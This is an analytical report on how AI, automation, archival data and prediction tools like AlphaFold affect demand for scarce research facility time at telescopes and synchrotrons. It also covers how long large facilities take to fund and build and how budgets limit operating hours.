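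Astronomers use adaptive methods too. DESI's software analyses each night's data by the next morning, and the results determine which targets the telescope observes again. Most galaxies need only one observation. A quasar (a very bright galactic centre) gets up to four if it turns out to be distant enough, and otherwise drops to a low priority.

### Stopping at the right moment

Software can also save time by analysing data during a measurement. On the best nights, DESI collects signal up to about 2.5 times as fast as in standard conditions, so a fixed exposure would often be too long or too short. Its software estimates the signal during each exposure and closes the shutter when there is enough. The average completed field in the main survey received only 2 per cent more exposure than it needed.

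The same approach can keep a beamline from losing time on a bad sample. The AMX beamline first scans each crystal quickly, and the robot skips the full dataset if the crystal doesn't diffract X-rays. At the Cornell High Energy Synchrotron Source, groups get one to six days of beam time and until recently lacked tools to spot corrupted files as they came in. *Large Data Acquisition and Analytics at Synchrotron Radiation Facilities* (2026) presents a monitoring system that should let them step in before they lose much time. How much time such systems save depends on how often experiments fail. If a fault would have ruined the last six hours of a two-day visit and the team caught it after half an hour, the team would save 11 per cent of its beam time.

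### Changing samples automatically

Sample-changing robots have produced some of the clearest time savings. At Taiwan's synchrotron centre, the robot on an older crystallography beamline takes about four minutes to change a sample, while those on two newer beamlines take 20 seconds (Chou, Tseng and colleagues, *The current status and future prospects of the Synchrotron Radiation Protein Crystallography*, 2025). For 384 crystals, the faster robots would cut the time spent changing samples from nearly 26 hours to about two.

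Neutron experiments gain in a different way, because many samples have to be very cold. Without a sample changer, users load, cool, measure, warm and remove each sample in turn. A changer can hold N samples and cool them all together. If loading takes t₁, cooling t₂, and warming and removal t₄, *Sample changers for direct geometry neutron chopper spectrometers* gives the time saved as:

time saved = (N − 1)(t₁ + t₂ + t₄)

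If those steps take five hours in total, a changer that holds four samples saves 15 hours. If each measurement also takes five hours, the whole experiment takes 25 hours instead of 40.

### Recording thousands of objects at once

Gains are much larger when an instrument can measure many objects in the same exposure. DESI has 5,000 optical fibres, each with a small robot that points it at a different object. In 13 months it observed more than 14 million galaxies and 4 million stars. Its shutter was open for roughly 1,900 hours of that time, which works out to about 9,500 objects per hour of exposure. With exposures as long as DESI's dark-sky average, an instrument that observed one object at a time would observe about three per hour.

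These instruments also let extra researchers use a telescope without taking time from others. DESI gives spare fibres to lower-priority targets from smaller projects, so an astronomer with a list of suitable objects can get data from an exposure that would have happened anyway. But the objects have to lie in the area DESI is observing and be bright enough for the planned exposure, so spare fibres don't help an astronomer who needs a whole night on one faint galaxy.

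### An AI agent at a Berkeley beamline

Some AI systems mainly make a facility easier to use. *Orchestrating agentic systems at ALS beamline 5.3.1 with Osprey and Bluesky* (2026) describes an AI agent at the Advanced Light Source (ALS) that plans experiments from users' descriptions in ordinary language. The agent builds each plan from operations that staff defined in advance, such as aligning a sample or scanning a range of angles. It chooses their order and settings, and looks up physical constants in a database instead of relying on the language model to supply them.

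The user can then approve, change or reject the plan. The beamline's normal software checks each approved plan against its safety limits and runs it, so the agent never controls the hardware directly. The user can stop the run at any time. If a request lacks information, the agent asks for it. When a user asked to study manganese at an X-ray energy of 25 keV, the agent instead proposed a scan around the correct value of about 6.5 keV.

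In tests on the beamline, the agent planned how to align and scan a thin film, and it planned a series of measurements on five metals. It also adapted one request to two simulated beamlines with different equipment. Preparing the five-metal experiment took an experienced user about four minutes by hand and about one minute with the agent. The measurement itself took the same time either way.

Saving three minutes frees 0.6 per cent of an eight-hour shift. A team that had to plan separately for each of 60 samples would save three hours, but most teams could reuse a plan. People who cannot write the beamline's code might save much more time than experts, which would make the agent more useful for widening access than for saving skilled users time.

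Another agent works on the ALS accelerator itself. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) report in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* that it cut the time needed to prepare a machine test by a factor of about 100, even compared with an expert writing the code. However, if staff would have written that code before their accelerator time began, the agent saves staff time but not accelerator time.

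### The Genesis Mission so far

The US Department of Energy is paying for much more work of this kind through the Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science announced in late 2025. The programme's first-year cohort has 297 projects (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026)). The department announced the first selections in July 2026 and another 18 in October, so most projects have had little time to produce results.

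The Blanco scheduler is an early result of Genesis, through which Hur and colleagues received part of their funding. SLAC, the California laboratory that runs the Linac Coherent Light Source, will lead one of the October projects, which will use AI to study catalysts. It will also take part in eight other Genesis projects, on subjects including quantum materials and fusion (SLAC, 2026).

The programme may also take money from other research. Darío Gil, who leads it, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. If any money came from facility operations, Genesis could reduce the number of facility hours while helping researchers use them better.

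### Where faster measurement moves the limit

As measurement got faster between 2004 and 2023, crystallographers at the drug company AstraZeneca in Gothenburg increased the number of datasets they collected at synchrotrons more than tenfold, but the number of protein structures they produced only roughly doubled. The share of datasets that led to a structure fell from over 35 per cent to about 10 per cent (*Macromolecular crystallography from an industrial perspective*).

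In the early 2000s a single dataset took between 20 minutes and several hours, so the team tested every crystal before sending it to a synchrotron. Once measurements became quick, it probably made sense to send less promising crystals too. But ten times as much data didn't bring ten times as many structures, most likely because a shortage of good crystals and worthwhile targets had become the main limit.

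Chou and colleagues describe the same problem in Taiwan. Users now finish their samples sooner, but the beamline doesn't necessarily do more in a day. Staff could schedule two groups a day instead of one, but their own workload would rise sharply. Instead, they plan to automate one beamline completely and perhaps reserve its nights for unattended experiments. At AMX, the staff who monitor the accelerator at night have learned to fix the sample robot when it gets stuck.

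Faster experiments also produce more data. The newest of the Taiwanese beamlines has 500 terabytes of storage, compared with 120 on the oldest, and Chou and colleagues expect to need more computing power as automation increases. Storage is probably the easiest of these limits to relax, since a facility can buy more within months. AI researchers could analyse the extra data and monitor experiments overnight.

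Safety checks may also become a limit. If each measurement takes 30 seconds and a person needs a minute to approve it, the beamline is idle two-thirds of the time. Users can avoid this by approving a whole batch, but in an adaptive experiment nobody knows the later measurements in advance, so users would have to approve a range of settings and trust the software to stay within it. Staff also need to know whether a sample is toxic, flammable or radioactive before it goes into the beam, and checking could take much longer if AI researchers proposed hundreds of unfamiliar materials at once.

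## Research on existing data and predictions that replace measurements

A committee can award a facility hour only once, but any number of researchers can use the resulting data. Economists call data like this a non-rival good. Ten times as many astronomers could download the same Hubble image without waiting or using more telescope time. More researchers can therefore produce more research without more facility hours, as long as they can answer their questions with stored data. Sometimes they can also skip a measurement by predicting its result. The main test of this approach so far is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures.

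### What astronomers get from old data

The Mikulski Archive for Space Telescopes (MAST) holds data from more than 20 NASA missions, including Hubble and Webb. *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (Shaw, Novacescu and colleagues, 2025) identified more than 37,000 refereed papers that use these data. Software searched nearly 40 journals for mission names, and staff then checked how each paper used the data. They counted only papers that drew a scientific conclusion from their own analysis, which excluded those that merely mention Hubble or describe an instrument. When staff rechecked a sample, about 5 per cent of the original decisions on this point were wrong.

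Shaw and colleagues call a paper archival if none of its authors belonged to the team that requested the observations. By 1998, eight years after Hubble's launch, archival papers using Hubble data had begun to outnumber the teams' own, and they are now published more than three times as often. Webb began science operations in July 2022, and about a third of its papers already come from outside the original teams.

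The Hubble teams published roughly the same number of papers each year from 1999 to 2010, probably because they had caught up with the supply of new data, and they have published more since. Archival output must therefore have at least tripled since 1998, even though Hubble has no more observing time per year than it did then. This is some of the best evidence that researchers can produce more without more facility hours. Each new hour does not necessarily lead to three archival papers for every team paper, because the teams mostly publish on observations from the last few years, while archival researchers can draw on more than three decades of them.

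Observations vary widely in how useful they are to other researchers. Hubble's Treasury programmes are usually large, and their teams design them to serve many kinds of research. The table gives Shaw and colleagues' median figures for each type of programme.

| Type of Hubble programme | Number | Papers per programme | Papers per orbit | Citations per orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 49 | 80 | 0.44 | 28.3 |
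| Large | 308 | 15 | 0.13 | 7.1 |
| Medium | 468 | 8 | 0.17 | 7.7 |
| Small | 1,210 | 6 | 0.28 | 11.3 |
| Very small | 4,146 | 3 | 0.67 | 21.5 |

Treasury programmes lead to more than three times as many papers per orbit as other large programmes. Very small programmes appear to do even better, but a paper that uses several programmes counts once for each of them, and one archival paper used data from 1,652. This double counting raises the papers-per-orbit figure most for very small programmes, because they use so few orbits.

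Most papers have little influence, whoever writes them. For a typical mission, the most-cited tenth of papers receive half of all citations, and the least-cited half receive a tenth. Archival papers can reach the top group, and two from MAST have more than 10,000 citations each. But publishing ten times as many routine archival papers would increase their total value by much less than a factor of ten.

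### Why so few archival proposals succeed

Archival proposals for Webb need no telescope time, but they succeed almost as rarely as proposals to observe. In Cycle 5, STScI accepted 24 of 231 proposals for archival or theoretical work, or 10.4 per cent, compared with 8.8 per cent of ordinary observing proposals. The success rate was 12 per cent for regular archival projects, 15 per cent for larger "legacy" ones and 8 per cent for theory.

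These applicants are most likely competing for money, since researchers don't need an award to use the archive. Most Webb data become public within a year, and 28 per cent of the hours awarded in Cycle 5 will produce data that anyone can use immediately. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz don't explain what set the number of awards, but they say that a committee reviews the budgets of successful teams.

By the end of 2024, Shaw and colleagues had counted 1,363 papers based on Webb data, so about 450 came from outside the original teams. Three cycles had begun by then. If STScI had funded 24 archival projects in each cycle, those 72 projects would have needed to produce more than six papers each to account for those 450, so many archival researchers probably worked without a Webb grant.

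The 24 awards are therefore a poor measure of how much archival research is possible. Grants for this research pay largely for people's time, so cheap AI labour would directly increase how much of it can be done.

### A telescope whose users share every image

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began a ten-year survey on 29 June 2026. It will photograph the entire southern sky every few nights, according to the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026). Astronomers all work from the same images and do not normally apply to point the telescope at their own targets, so an extra user takes no observing time from anyone else.

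Rubin's software compares each new image with an older one of the same patch of sky and issues an alert whenever something has moved or changed in brightness. The alerts began in February 2026. Corder (2026), in *NOIRLab Science Programs*, reports more than two million alerts in a single night, each published within two minutes of detection.

The full dataset will take longer. Blum (2026) puts the first two data previews at about 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent of the whole survey, and the first full release at about 10 per cent. Rubin Observatory expects that release by the end of June 2028, because a year of observations takes another year to process (*Early Science Program*). Even so, *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* reports that the first preview contained 93 previously unknown solar system objects.

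Researchers are already using Rubin's images for purposes other than the ones they were taken for. Virgo III, a very faint galaxy that orbits the Milky Way, lay in a field that Rubin observed for its first public pictures. In *A Deep Look at the Ultra-Faint Milky Way Satellite Virgo III*, Pai, Drlica-Wagner and colleagues (2026) used about 10.5 hours of exposures of that field to identify 114 stars that probably belong to the galaxy, compared with 25 when astronomers discovered it. A committee might well have refused a request for 10.5 hours on a large telescope to study that one galaxy.

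Chandler, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), in *Tails and Trails*, found a way to study individual exposures before the observatory released them. The July release contained only catalogues and images that combine many exposures. But in some places at the edge of the coverage, the combined image contains only one or two exposures, so it is nearly as good as a single exposure. The team calculated where known comets and asteroids should have been at the time of those exposures and looked for them at those positions.

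However, access to Rubin's data is also limited. Most of the data stay restricted for two years to researchers with data rights, according to the *Korean Rubin Science Workshop*. Limited bandwidth also forced the observatory to split its second data preview into two releases. The observatory sends alerts within minutes but will hold back the images for 80 hours (Rubin Observatory, 2026). Funders can add bandwidth and computing much faster than they can build another Rubin.

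### An AI search of the Hubble archive

O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, used AI to search the Hubble archive for unusual objects. They began with small images of 99.6 million objects, all taken with the same camera and filter. A person who looked at one image a second without stopping would need more than three years to see them all.

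The system, AnomalyMatch, needs very few examples to start. O'Ryan and Gómez gave it three images of edge-on dusty disks around young stars, along with some images of ordinary objects. The system trained a neural network on these and on unlabelled images. When the network classified an unlabelled image with high confidence, the system treated that classification as correct and trained the network to give the same one for a distorted copy. The system then ranked images by how unusual they seemed. An expert labelled some of the highest-ranked ones, and the system trained the network again. The final training set had 375 unusual objects and 1,025 ordinary ones.

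Training took less than four hours, and scoring every image took two and a half days. O'Ryan and Gómez then looked at the 5,000 highest-scoring images, which showed 1,339 distinct objects. About 12 per cent were ordinary. Roughly 750 of the others did not appear in any earlier paper. These included 417 merging or interacting galaxies and 86 candidate gravitational lenses. A gravitational lens is a galaxy whose gravity bends and magnifies the light of a more distant one.

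The search found no new edge-on disks, its original target. O'Ryan and Gómez attribute this partly to how few disks Hubble has observed through that filter, a limit that a better algorithm can't remove.

Ten teams running this search would find mostly the same galaxies. Suppose that one research effort would find a share s of the results hidden in an archive, and that ten efforts of the same size search independently. Together they would find:

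share found = 1 − (1 − s)¹⁰

If one effort finds 2 per cent of the discoverable results in an archive, ten independent efforts find 18 per cent, about nine times as much. If one effort finds 20 per cent, ten find 89 per cent, about four and a half times as much. Extra researchers therefore help most in archives that people have barely explored. They help less if they all use the same AI model and have similar ideas. A committee that awards telescope time can reject a duplicate project, but nobody coordinates archival work in the same way.

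### How archive discoveries add to demand

Many archive discoveries lead to new requests for telescope time. The 86 candidate lenses, for example, need either computer modelling or new observations to confirm them. O'Ryan and Gómez do not estimate how much telescope time this would take. If each candidate needed an hour on a large ground-based telescope, the whole list would take about ten nights. That is little time compared with the years of Hubble observations used in the search, but an applicant would still have to compete for those nights.

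Rubin could add far more demand. It takes pictures through coloured filters but does not record spectra, so astronomers usually need another telescope to measure an object's composition or precise distance. Most alerts come from objects such as variable stars and known asteroids, and need no follow-up. But if one alert in 100,000 needed an hour on another telescope, a night with two million alerts would create 20 hours of demand, more than two telescopes could meet by observing for nine hours each. By comparison, Corder reports 18 responses to alerts from the first public stream, using instruments on several telescopes.

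Rubin Observatory says the Gemini Observatory has reserved 120 hours over three years for the most surprising discoveries, rare objects that would fade before a normal proposal could succeed. That is 40 hours a year, less than 1 per cent of the time on Gemini's two telescopes. The programme opened on 6 July 2026, and its data become public at once, according to Gemini Observatory's *Launching 'Once in a Rubin Gem' for LSST follow-ups* (2026).

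The researcher who found Rubin's possible dwarf planet works on improving the observatory's software for detecting distant moving objects. He found it in images from March to July 2026, and astronomers have yet to confirm it, according to SLAC's *NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory reveals its first dwarf planet candidate* (2026). AI researchers could also improve such software, but every improvement would add to the number of objects that astronomers want to observe again.

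Archival research can also save telescope time. An astronomer may discover that Hubble has already observed a target, or use old images to choose the best 10 candidates from a list of 100. It is hard to say whether archival research increases or reduces overall demand for existing telescopes. Rubin seems very likely to increase it, because its survey produces new candidates every night.

### AlphaFold and the demand for measured structures

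A protein is a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what it does. Researchers measure these shapes mainly with X-rays and cryo-electron microscopes. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. In July 2021, DeepMind released predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins. DeepMind trained the model on structures that researchers had already measured and put in the Protein Data Bank, which makes it one of the most successful uses of archived facility data.

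AI structure prediction works best on single proteins that hold a stable shape and resemble proteins in the training data. The model gives a confidence score for each part of the chain, which helps researchers judge what to trust. It does worse on loose regions that have no fixed shape and, as *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) notes, on kinds of structure that nobody has measured before. A single predicted structure doesn't show how a protein moves or how a drug changes its shape. Later versions of the model can predict how some proteins bind to other molecules, but researchers still need experiments to check the important cases.

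Predictions also help researchers work out structures from new measurements. An X-ray detector records the brightness of each scattered beam but not its phase, which describes where the peaks of the wave fall. Crystallographers need both to calculate a structure. They can estimate the phases from the known structure of a similar protein. When there wasn't one, they often had to make new crystals containing heavy atoms and collect more data, but now they can often use an AlphaFold prediction instead. In cryo-electron microscopy, researchers can fit a predicted structure into a blurry map and then correct the structure. About a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 came from papers that cite AlphaFold 2.

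Ryan Hill, the economist who studied astronomers' cloudy nights, and Carolyn Stein found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026) that the rate at which researchers determine structures by experiment had stayed almost unchanged. If predictions simply replaced measurements, researchers should have deposited fewer structures after 2021, and they did not. Hill and Stein's data run from 2017 to 2024, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*.

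The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit experimental structures at a 45 to 49 per cent higher rate. Their structures are also more unusual, but have lower resolution. The lab describes these results as associations. Google DeepMind partly funded the work, but the lab kept control of the methods.

Both findings could be true. The laboratories that adopted AlphaFold may already have been more productive. They may also have used beam time or microscope time that would otherwise have gone to other groups, in which case their gains would not raise the total. Hill and Stein's result is the better guide to demand across the field because it covers everyone's structures.

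Figures from the facilities are harder to interpret. Requests for beam time at the ESRF fell between 2017 and 2023, but they come from all the sciences, and the synchrotron closed for an upgrade during that period. Structural biologists got most of the shifts they requested for 2023, but faster beamlines could explain that as well as AlphaFold could. The number of structures solved by cryo-electron microscopy kept growing rapidly after 2021. That growth began long before AlphaFold, so it doesn't prove that predictions increased demand, but it makes a large fall in demand very unlikely.

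The most plausible explanation is that researchers stopped measuring some structures that they could now predict and moved on to harder ones. The more unusual structures in the Innovation Growth Lab's analysis fit this explanation. Output did not rise, even though predictions save some crystallographers an extra round of measurements. If beam time had been the main limit, they should have used the saved time to solve more structures. A shortage of good samples would explain why they didn't.

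### What stored data and predictions cannot supply

Archives are much less useful for experiments on samples than for astronomy. Astronomers with different questions can often use the same image of the sky, but a beamline dataset usually describes one sample under one set of conditions. If a chemist has made a new catalyst, even a large number of AI researchers searching the archive won't find measurements of it.

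Rare and brief events cause a different problem. Rubin returns to a given patch of sky every few nights, so it will usually miss a flash that lasts an hour. When two neutron stars merge, the visible glow fades within days. Rubin may record the glow, but if no other telescope takes a spectrum that week, AI researchers who study the images a year later will have no way to get one.

Predictions still need new measurements, because researchers have to test them on cases the model has not seen. In CASP, a competition held regularly since 1994, researchers predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, so the organisers depend on a supply of new structures. AlphaFold was also trained on an unusually good archive, with decades of measured structures in one public database. Few other fields that depend on facilities have a comparable archive.

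Researchers can test a model by measuring a random sample of what it predicts. If a model makes predictions about 10,000 proteins and 95 per cent are correct, measuring 100 at random would give its accuracy to within about 4 percentage points. But this would not identify most of the 500 wrong predictions, so a company about to spend years developing a drug for one of the proteins would still want to measure it.

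## How facilities are funded and built, and how long it takes

Some questions require a new facility because they need measurements that no existing telescope or beamline can make. According to the US National Science Foundation's *Research Infrastructure Guide* (2025), developing an idea for one of the largest projects it funds can take ten years or more, design typically takes four to five, and construction four to ten. At that pace, a facility that AI researchers proposed in 2027 would probably not open before 2045.

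Whether AI could bring that date forward depends on what takes up the time. Engineers spend some of those years solving technical problems, but projects also spend years waiting for money, permits or agreement between governments.

### From proposal to full use

Scientists in a field usually have to agree on a priority first, because governments seldom pay for two rival machines that each cost billions. American astronomers set theirs in a survey that the National Academies run about every ten years. CERN's member states set theirs when they update the European strategy for particle physics. Meanwhile, small groups test prototypes and roughly estimate costs.

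NSF divides the design stage into three phases. In the first, engineers work out the technical requirements and estimate the cost by comparison with similar projects. In the second, they estimate the cost from the individual parts. In the third, they produce plans ready for construction. Outside experts review the project after each phase, and NSF can drop it even if it passes. NSF can ask Congress for construction money only if the project passes the second review. The design stage usually costs about a tenth as much as construction.

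The third phase lasts at least as long as Congress takes to decide on NSF's budget request, even if an AI could finish the final drawings in a week.

An international facility also needs governments to agree on a site, a legal structure and each country's share of the cost. Countries often pay part of their share in components that their own companies and laboratories make. Builders need permits too, and getting them for a contested site can take longer than designing the facility.

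The US Department of Energy's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026) sets out five "critical decisions", each of which lets a project commit more money. The table shows them for a workshop at SLAC, with dates from the department's *Basic Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which explains the budget request for most of its X-ray and neutron sources.

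| Critical decision | What the department approves | Date for the SLAC workshop |
|---|---|---|
| CD-0 | The need for a project | December 2019 |
| CD-1 | The preferred solution and a cost range | October 2023 |
| CD-2 | A fixed scope, schedule and cost | Late 2026 (planned) |
| CD-3 | The start of construction | Late 2026 (planned) |
| CD-4 | Completion | Spring 2030 (planned) |

SLAC plans to build a workshop of at most 2,000 square metres to repair the superconducting parts of its X-ray laser. The project is scheduled to take about seven years to reach construction and more than ten to finish. The estimated cost has stayed at $94.5 million, but the part reserved for unexpected expenses has shrunk from $18.7 million to $4.0 million.

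After construction, staff test and tune the new machine, a stage called commissioning. Scientific output can take much longer to reach its full level. The Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope first observed the sky in 1979, and its first paper came out in 1980. Crabtree and Bryson, in *The Effectiveness of the Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope*, found that the telescope took about ten years to reach a steady output of around 75 papers a year. They attribute the increase to more reliable equipment and more competitive instruments. If output rose steadily from zero over those ten years, the telescope produced about 375 fewer papers than it would have at its full rate, a loss of five years' output.

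Some facilities start faster. Webb data led to more than 1,300 papers in the telescope's first two and a half years. Nobody could repair Webb after launch, so NASA had to make its instruments reliable beforehand, and thousands of astronomers were waiting for the data.

### Four histories of cost and delay

The table compares early plans for four large facilities with what happened or what their builders now expect.

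| Facility | Early cost estimate | Latest cost | Early target for science | Actual or expected start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Webb Space Telescope | about $1 billion (late 1990s) | about $10 billion | 2007 | 2022 |
| Rubin Observatory (NSF's share) | $473 million (2014) | about $570 million | 2022 | 2026 |
| European Spallation Source | €1.84 billion (2013 prices) | higher, not yet final | 2023 | 2027, under a schedule agreed in 2021 |
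| Future Circular Collider, first stage | about CHF 10.5 billion (2018) | about CHF 15 billion (2025 estimate) | about 2040 | late 2040s, if approved |

The size of Webb's cost overrun depends on which estimate is used. In the late 1990s, NASA hoped to build the telescope for about $1 billion, roughly a tenth of what it eventually cost. The formal budget set in 2009 was about $5 billion, roughly half the eventual cost, with launch planned for 2014. Webb launched in December 2021.

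An independent panel concluded in 2010 that Webb's main problems were in budgeting and management, not technology. The project had too little money in reserve, so managers postponed work, which made it more expensive. A 2018 review estimated that human errors, such as badly fastened parts on the sunshield, had also added about $600 million to the cost and a year and a half to the schedule.

The starting point also matters at the Department of Energy, where an office can win more freedom to approve its own projects if 90 per cent of them finish within 10 per cent of their original cost and schedule. The department measures this from CD-2, when a project may already be several years old, so earlier increases in the estimate don't count. The Office of Science qualified under the previous rules, according to its *Office of Science is Exempt from DOE Order 413.3B* (2011).

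Some Department of Energy projects still exceed their budgets. The upgrade of the Advanced Light Source (ALS) had a budget of $590 million when construction won approval in 2022. Congress has now provided a total of $690 million, and the department has requested another $50 million for 2027. The department expects to finish the upgrade in the summer of 2030, but it had not set a new total cost when it made the request.

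Rubin Observatory's overrun was much smaller. The whole observatory cost about $660 million to build, in 2019 dollars, according to figures that De Becker reproduces, and the Department of Energy paid for the camera. NSF's share rose mostly because the pandemic stopped work in Chile for months. Rubin released its first images in June 2025 and began its main survey a year later, as NSF announced.

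Astronomers recommended a telescope like Rubin about 25 years before its survey, and roughly half of that time passed before NSF began construction in 2014. Private donors shortened the wait a little by paying for the main mirror, which the University of Arizona cast in 2008.

The European Spallation Source had a similar wait. Scientists published a full design in 2002, but governments did not fund it. They chose Lund as the site in 2009, and construction began in 2014. Engineers used some of those 12 years to simplify the design, but the need for more design work does not explain most of the delay.

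CERN has studied the Future Circular Collider since 2014. Its first stage would collide electrons with their antiparticles in a new 91-kilometre tunnel and measure the Higgs boson far more precisely than the LHC can. The estimated cost rose by more than 40 per cent between 2018 and 2025, partly because of inflation and partly because the design now has four collision points instead of two.

CERN planned for its member states to decide on the collider in about 2028 and for construction to start in the early 2030s. Part of the wait is deliberate, because CERN needs much of its money and staff for the upgraded LHC, which it plans to run until about 2041. A later stage, with proton collisions at much higher energy, would not start until the 2070s.

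### Engineering time and waiting time

To illustrate how much difference faster engineering would make, suppose a hypothetical facility takes 20 years to complete: six for design, five waiting for funding, seven for construction and two for commissioning. The table shows the effect of two changes.

| Change | Design | Funding | Construction | Commissioning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 20 years |
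| AI halves design and commissioning | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 16 years |
| Funders decide immediately | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 15 years |
| Both | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 11 years |

Halving the time spent on design and commissioning would save four years, while eliminating the wait for funding would save five. Even if AI reduced design and commissioning time to zero, the facility would still take 12 years.

The Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee is 3.6 times oversubscribed, according to the US Department of Energy, which plans to add a second target that would supply neutrons to more instruments. The department approved the concept in November 2020 and now estimates the cost at $2 billion. Congress had provided about $366 million by the end of the 2026 budget year, and the department requested $85 million for 2027. At $85 million a year, the rest would take about 19 years to arrive.

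Congress usually provides more money per year once construction begins, so 19 years is not a forecast. But engineers cannot build a $2 billion facility on $85 million a year, however quickly they complete the design.

The wait for beamlines at the NSLS-II synchrotron is even harder to attribute to engineering, because the ring already exists and has room for about 30 more beamlines beyond the 29 working and three under construction. The department has requested no money in 2027 for the project to build the next group. ALS, by contrast, has no room for more. The number of beamlines at a facility can therefore be limited by either space or funding.

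### The American giant telescopes

Two American-led groups want to build optical telescopes with mirrors roughly three times as wide as today's largest. The Giant Magellan Telescope would stand in Chile, and the Thirty Meter Telescope on Maunakea in Hawaii. Neither has federal construction money. The European Southern Observatory is already building a larger one, the Extremely Large Telescope, in Chile.

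The Giant Magellan Telescope is closer to completion. It has nearly $1 billion in private funding and entered NSF's final design phase in June 2025, according to McDonald Observatory's *Giant Magellan Telescope Advances to National Science Foundation Final Design Phase* (2025). The telescope's organisation said at the time that the project was 40 per cent under construction, with several main mirrors made and the foundation dug. Daniel Jaffe, who leads the consortium, aims to finish the final design by mid-2027. Full construction would then begin in the 2028 budget year if NSF and Congress agree, according to Space.com's *This giant telescope could discover habitable exoplanets and secrets of our universe*.

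In 2025 NSF decided it could not afford two telescopes that each cost billions. It chose the Giant Magellan and withdrew support for the Thirty Meter Telescope, as Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025) reported. On 2 December 2026 NSF partly reversed that decision, announcing that the Thirty Meter Telescope would also enter the final design phase, after a year of progress on its technical plans, finances, governance and site.

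The telescope project must meet targets every quarter to stay in its current phase, and even passing the final review would not guarantee construction. The organisation behind the telescope is not currently asking NSF for money.

The Thirty Meter Telescope remains unbuilt more than a decade after its planned start, and much of the delay has had little to do with engineering. Many Native Hawaiians consider its planned site, Maunakea, sacred, and opposition and legal challenges have held the project up for years, according to Construction Briefing's *US pulls funding for US$2.4bn Hawaii space telescope*. Protesters blocked the road to the site in 2015 and 2019. Hawaii's supreme court cancelled the building permit in 2015 and upheld a new one in 2018.

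### Hours lost to operating budgets

NSF expects a major facility to operate for 20 to 40 years, and says that running it often costs far more than building it. If a telescope's annual running costs are 5 per cent of its construction price, it will have cost as much to run as to build after 20 years. When money is short, operators can cut operating hours, as the ESRF and ISIS have done in Europe.

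The United States also plans to run its machines for fewer hours. The table gives the Department of Energy's figures for its X-ray and neutron sources. The US budget year starts in October of the previous calendar year, so budget year 2027 has already begun.

| Facility | Hours run, 2025 | Hours planned, 2026 | Hours in request, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Light Source | 2,583 | 1,850 | 1,515 |
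| Advanced Photon Source | 4,809 | 4,000 | 4,100 |
| NSLS-II | 4,783 | 4,000 | 4,100 |
| Stanford Synchrotron Radiation Lightsource | 5,106 | 4,080 | 4,100 |
| Linac Coherent Light Source | 7,053 | 4,360 | 4,510 |
| Spallation Neutron Source | 4,364 | 3,956 | 4,100 |
| High Flux Isotope Reactor | 1,383 | 2,924 | 2,296 |
| Total | 30,081 | 25,170 | 24,721 |

The 2027 total is 18 per cent lower than in 2025. Some of the reduction comes from upgrades to ALS and the Linac Coherent Light Source. But NSLS-II, the Advanced Photon Source and the Stanford synchrotron have no similar upgrade shutdown planned, and their combined hours still fall by 18 per cent between 2025 and 2026. Their funding rose by 16 per cent over the same period, so each hour costs more. In explaining its operating budget, the department cites inflation, supply costs, staffing and the expense of running new equipment.

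Each hour lost at a synchrotron affects every beamline. NSLS-II planned to run for 783 fewer hours in 2026 than it did in 2025. Across its 29 beamlines, that is a loss of about 22,700 beamline hours, or more than 2,800 eight-hour shifts. This is about a fifth of the shifts the ESRF granted to all its users in 2023.

The budget request does not give the number of hours each machine could run with full funding, but four of the seven facilities would run for exactly 4,100 hours in 2027, which is 82 per cent of 5,000. The figures for the Linac Coherent Light Source and the reactor are exactly 82 per cent of 5,500 and 2,800. The department therefore probably started from a round number of possible hours for most facilities and assumed enough money for 82 per cent of those hours. If so, full funding would increase running hours by about 22 per cent without any new construction.

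That would be a larger gain than the 16 per cent maximum that perfect scheduling could achieve at DESI, and it requires no scientific advance. University groups have made the same complaint about a wider set of machines, and the Association of American Universities (AAU) has stated that current funding does not fully support 28 of the department's large research facilities.

The 2027 request would raise spending on user facilities by 3 per cent but cut grants for materials research by 37 per cent and those for chemistry, geosciences and biosciences by 40 per cent. The programme would pay for 22 per cent fewer scientists and support staff. Demand for beam time might then fall because fewer people could afford to do the research, which would make the facilities look less oversubscribed.

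Congress has not accepted the president's proposals. The president requested $7.14 billion for the Office of Science as a whole, 13 per cent less than the $8.25 billion the office received for 2026. A House committee approved $8.53 billion in May, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Wright to discuss DOE budget with House Science, Space and Technology committee* (2026).

House appropriators backed cuts of 20 per cent for NSF and 17 per cent for NASA's science programmes, but in November senators proposed modest increases for both (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). In early December neither the agencies nor the facilities knew their budgets for the fiscal year that had begun on 1 October. A temporary funding law expires on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*).

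Late budgets are common. The president signed the 2026 science budget on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year it covered, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). If a facility cancels beam time in the autumn because it doesn't know how much money it will have, it can't easily make up that time later.

### Could AI speed up construction?

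AI could almost certainly speed up design. Engineers could use it to compare thousands of layouts instead of a handful, find conflicts between components before the parts are made, and update cost estimates whenever the design changes. AI agents could also draft much of the paperwork for each review.

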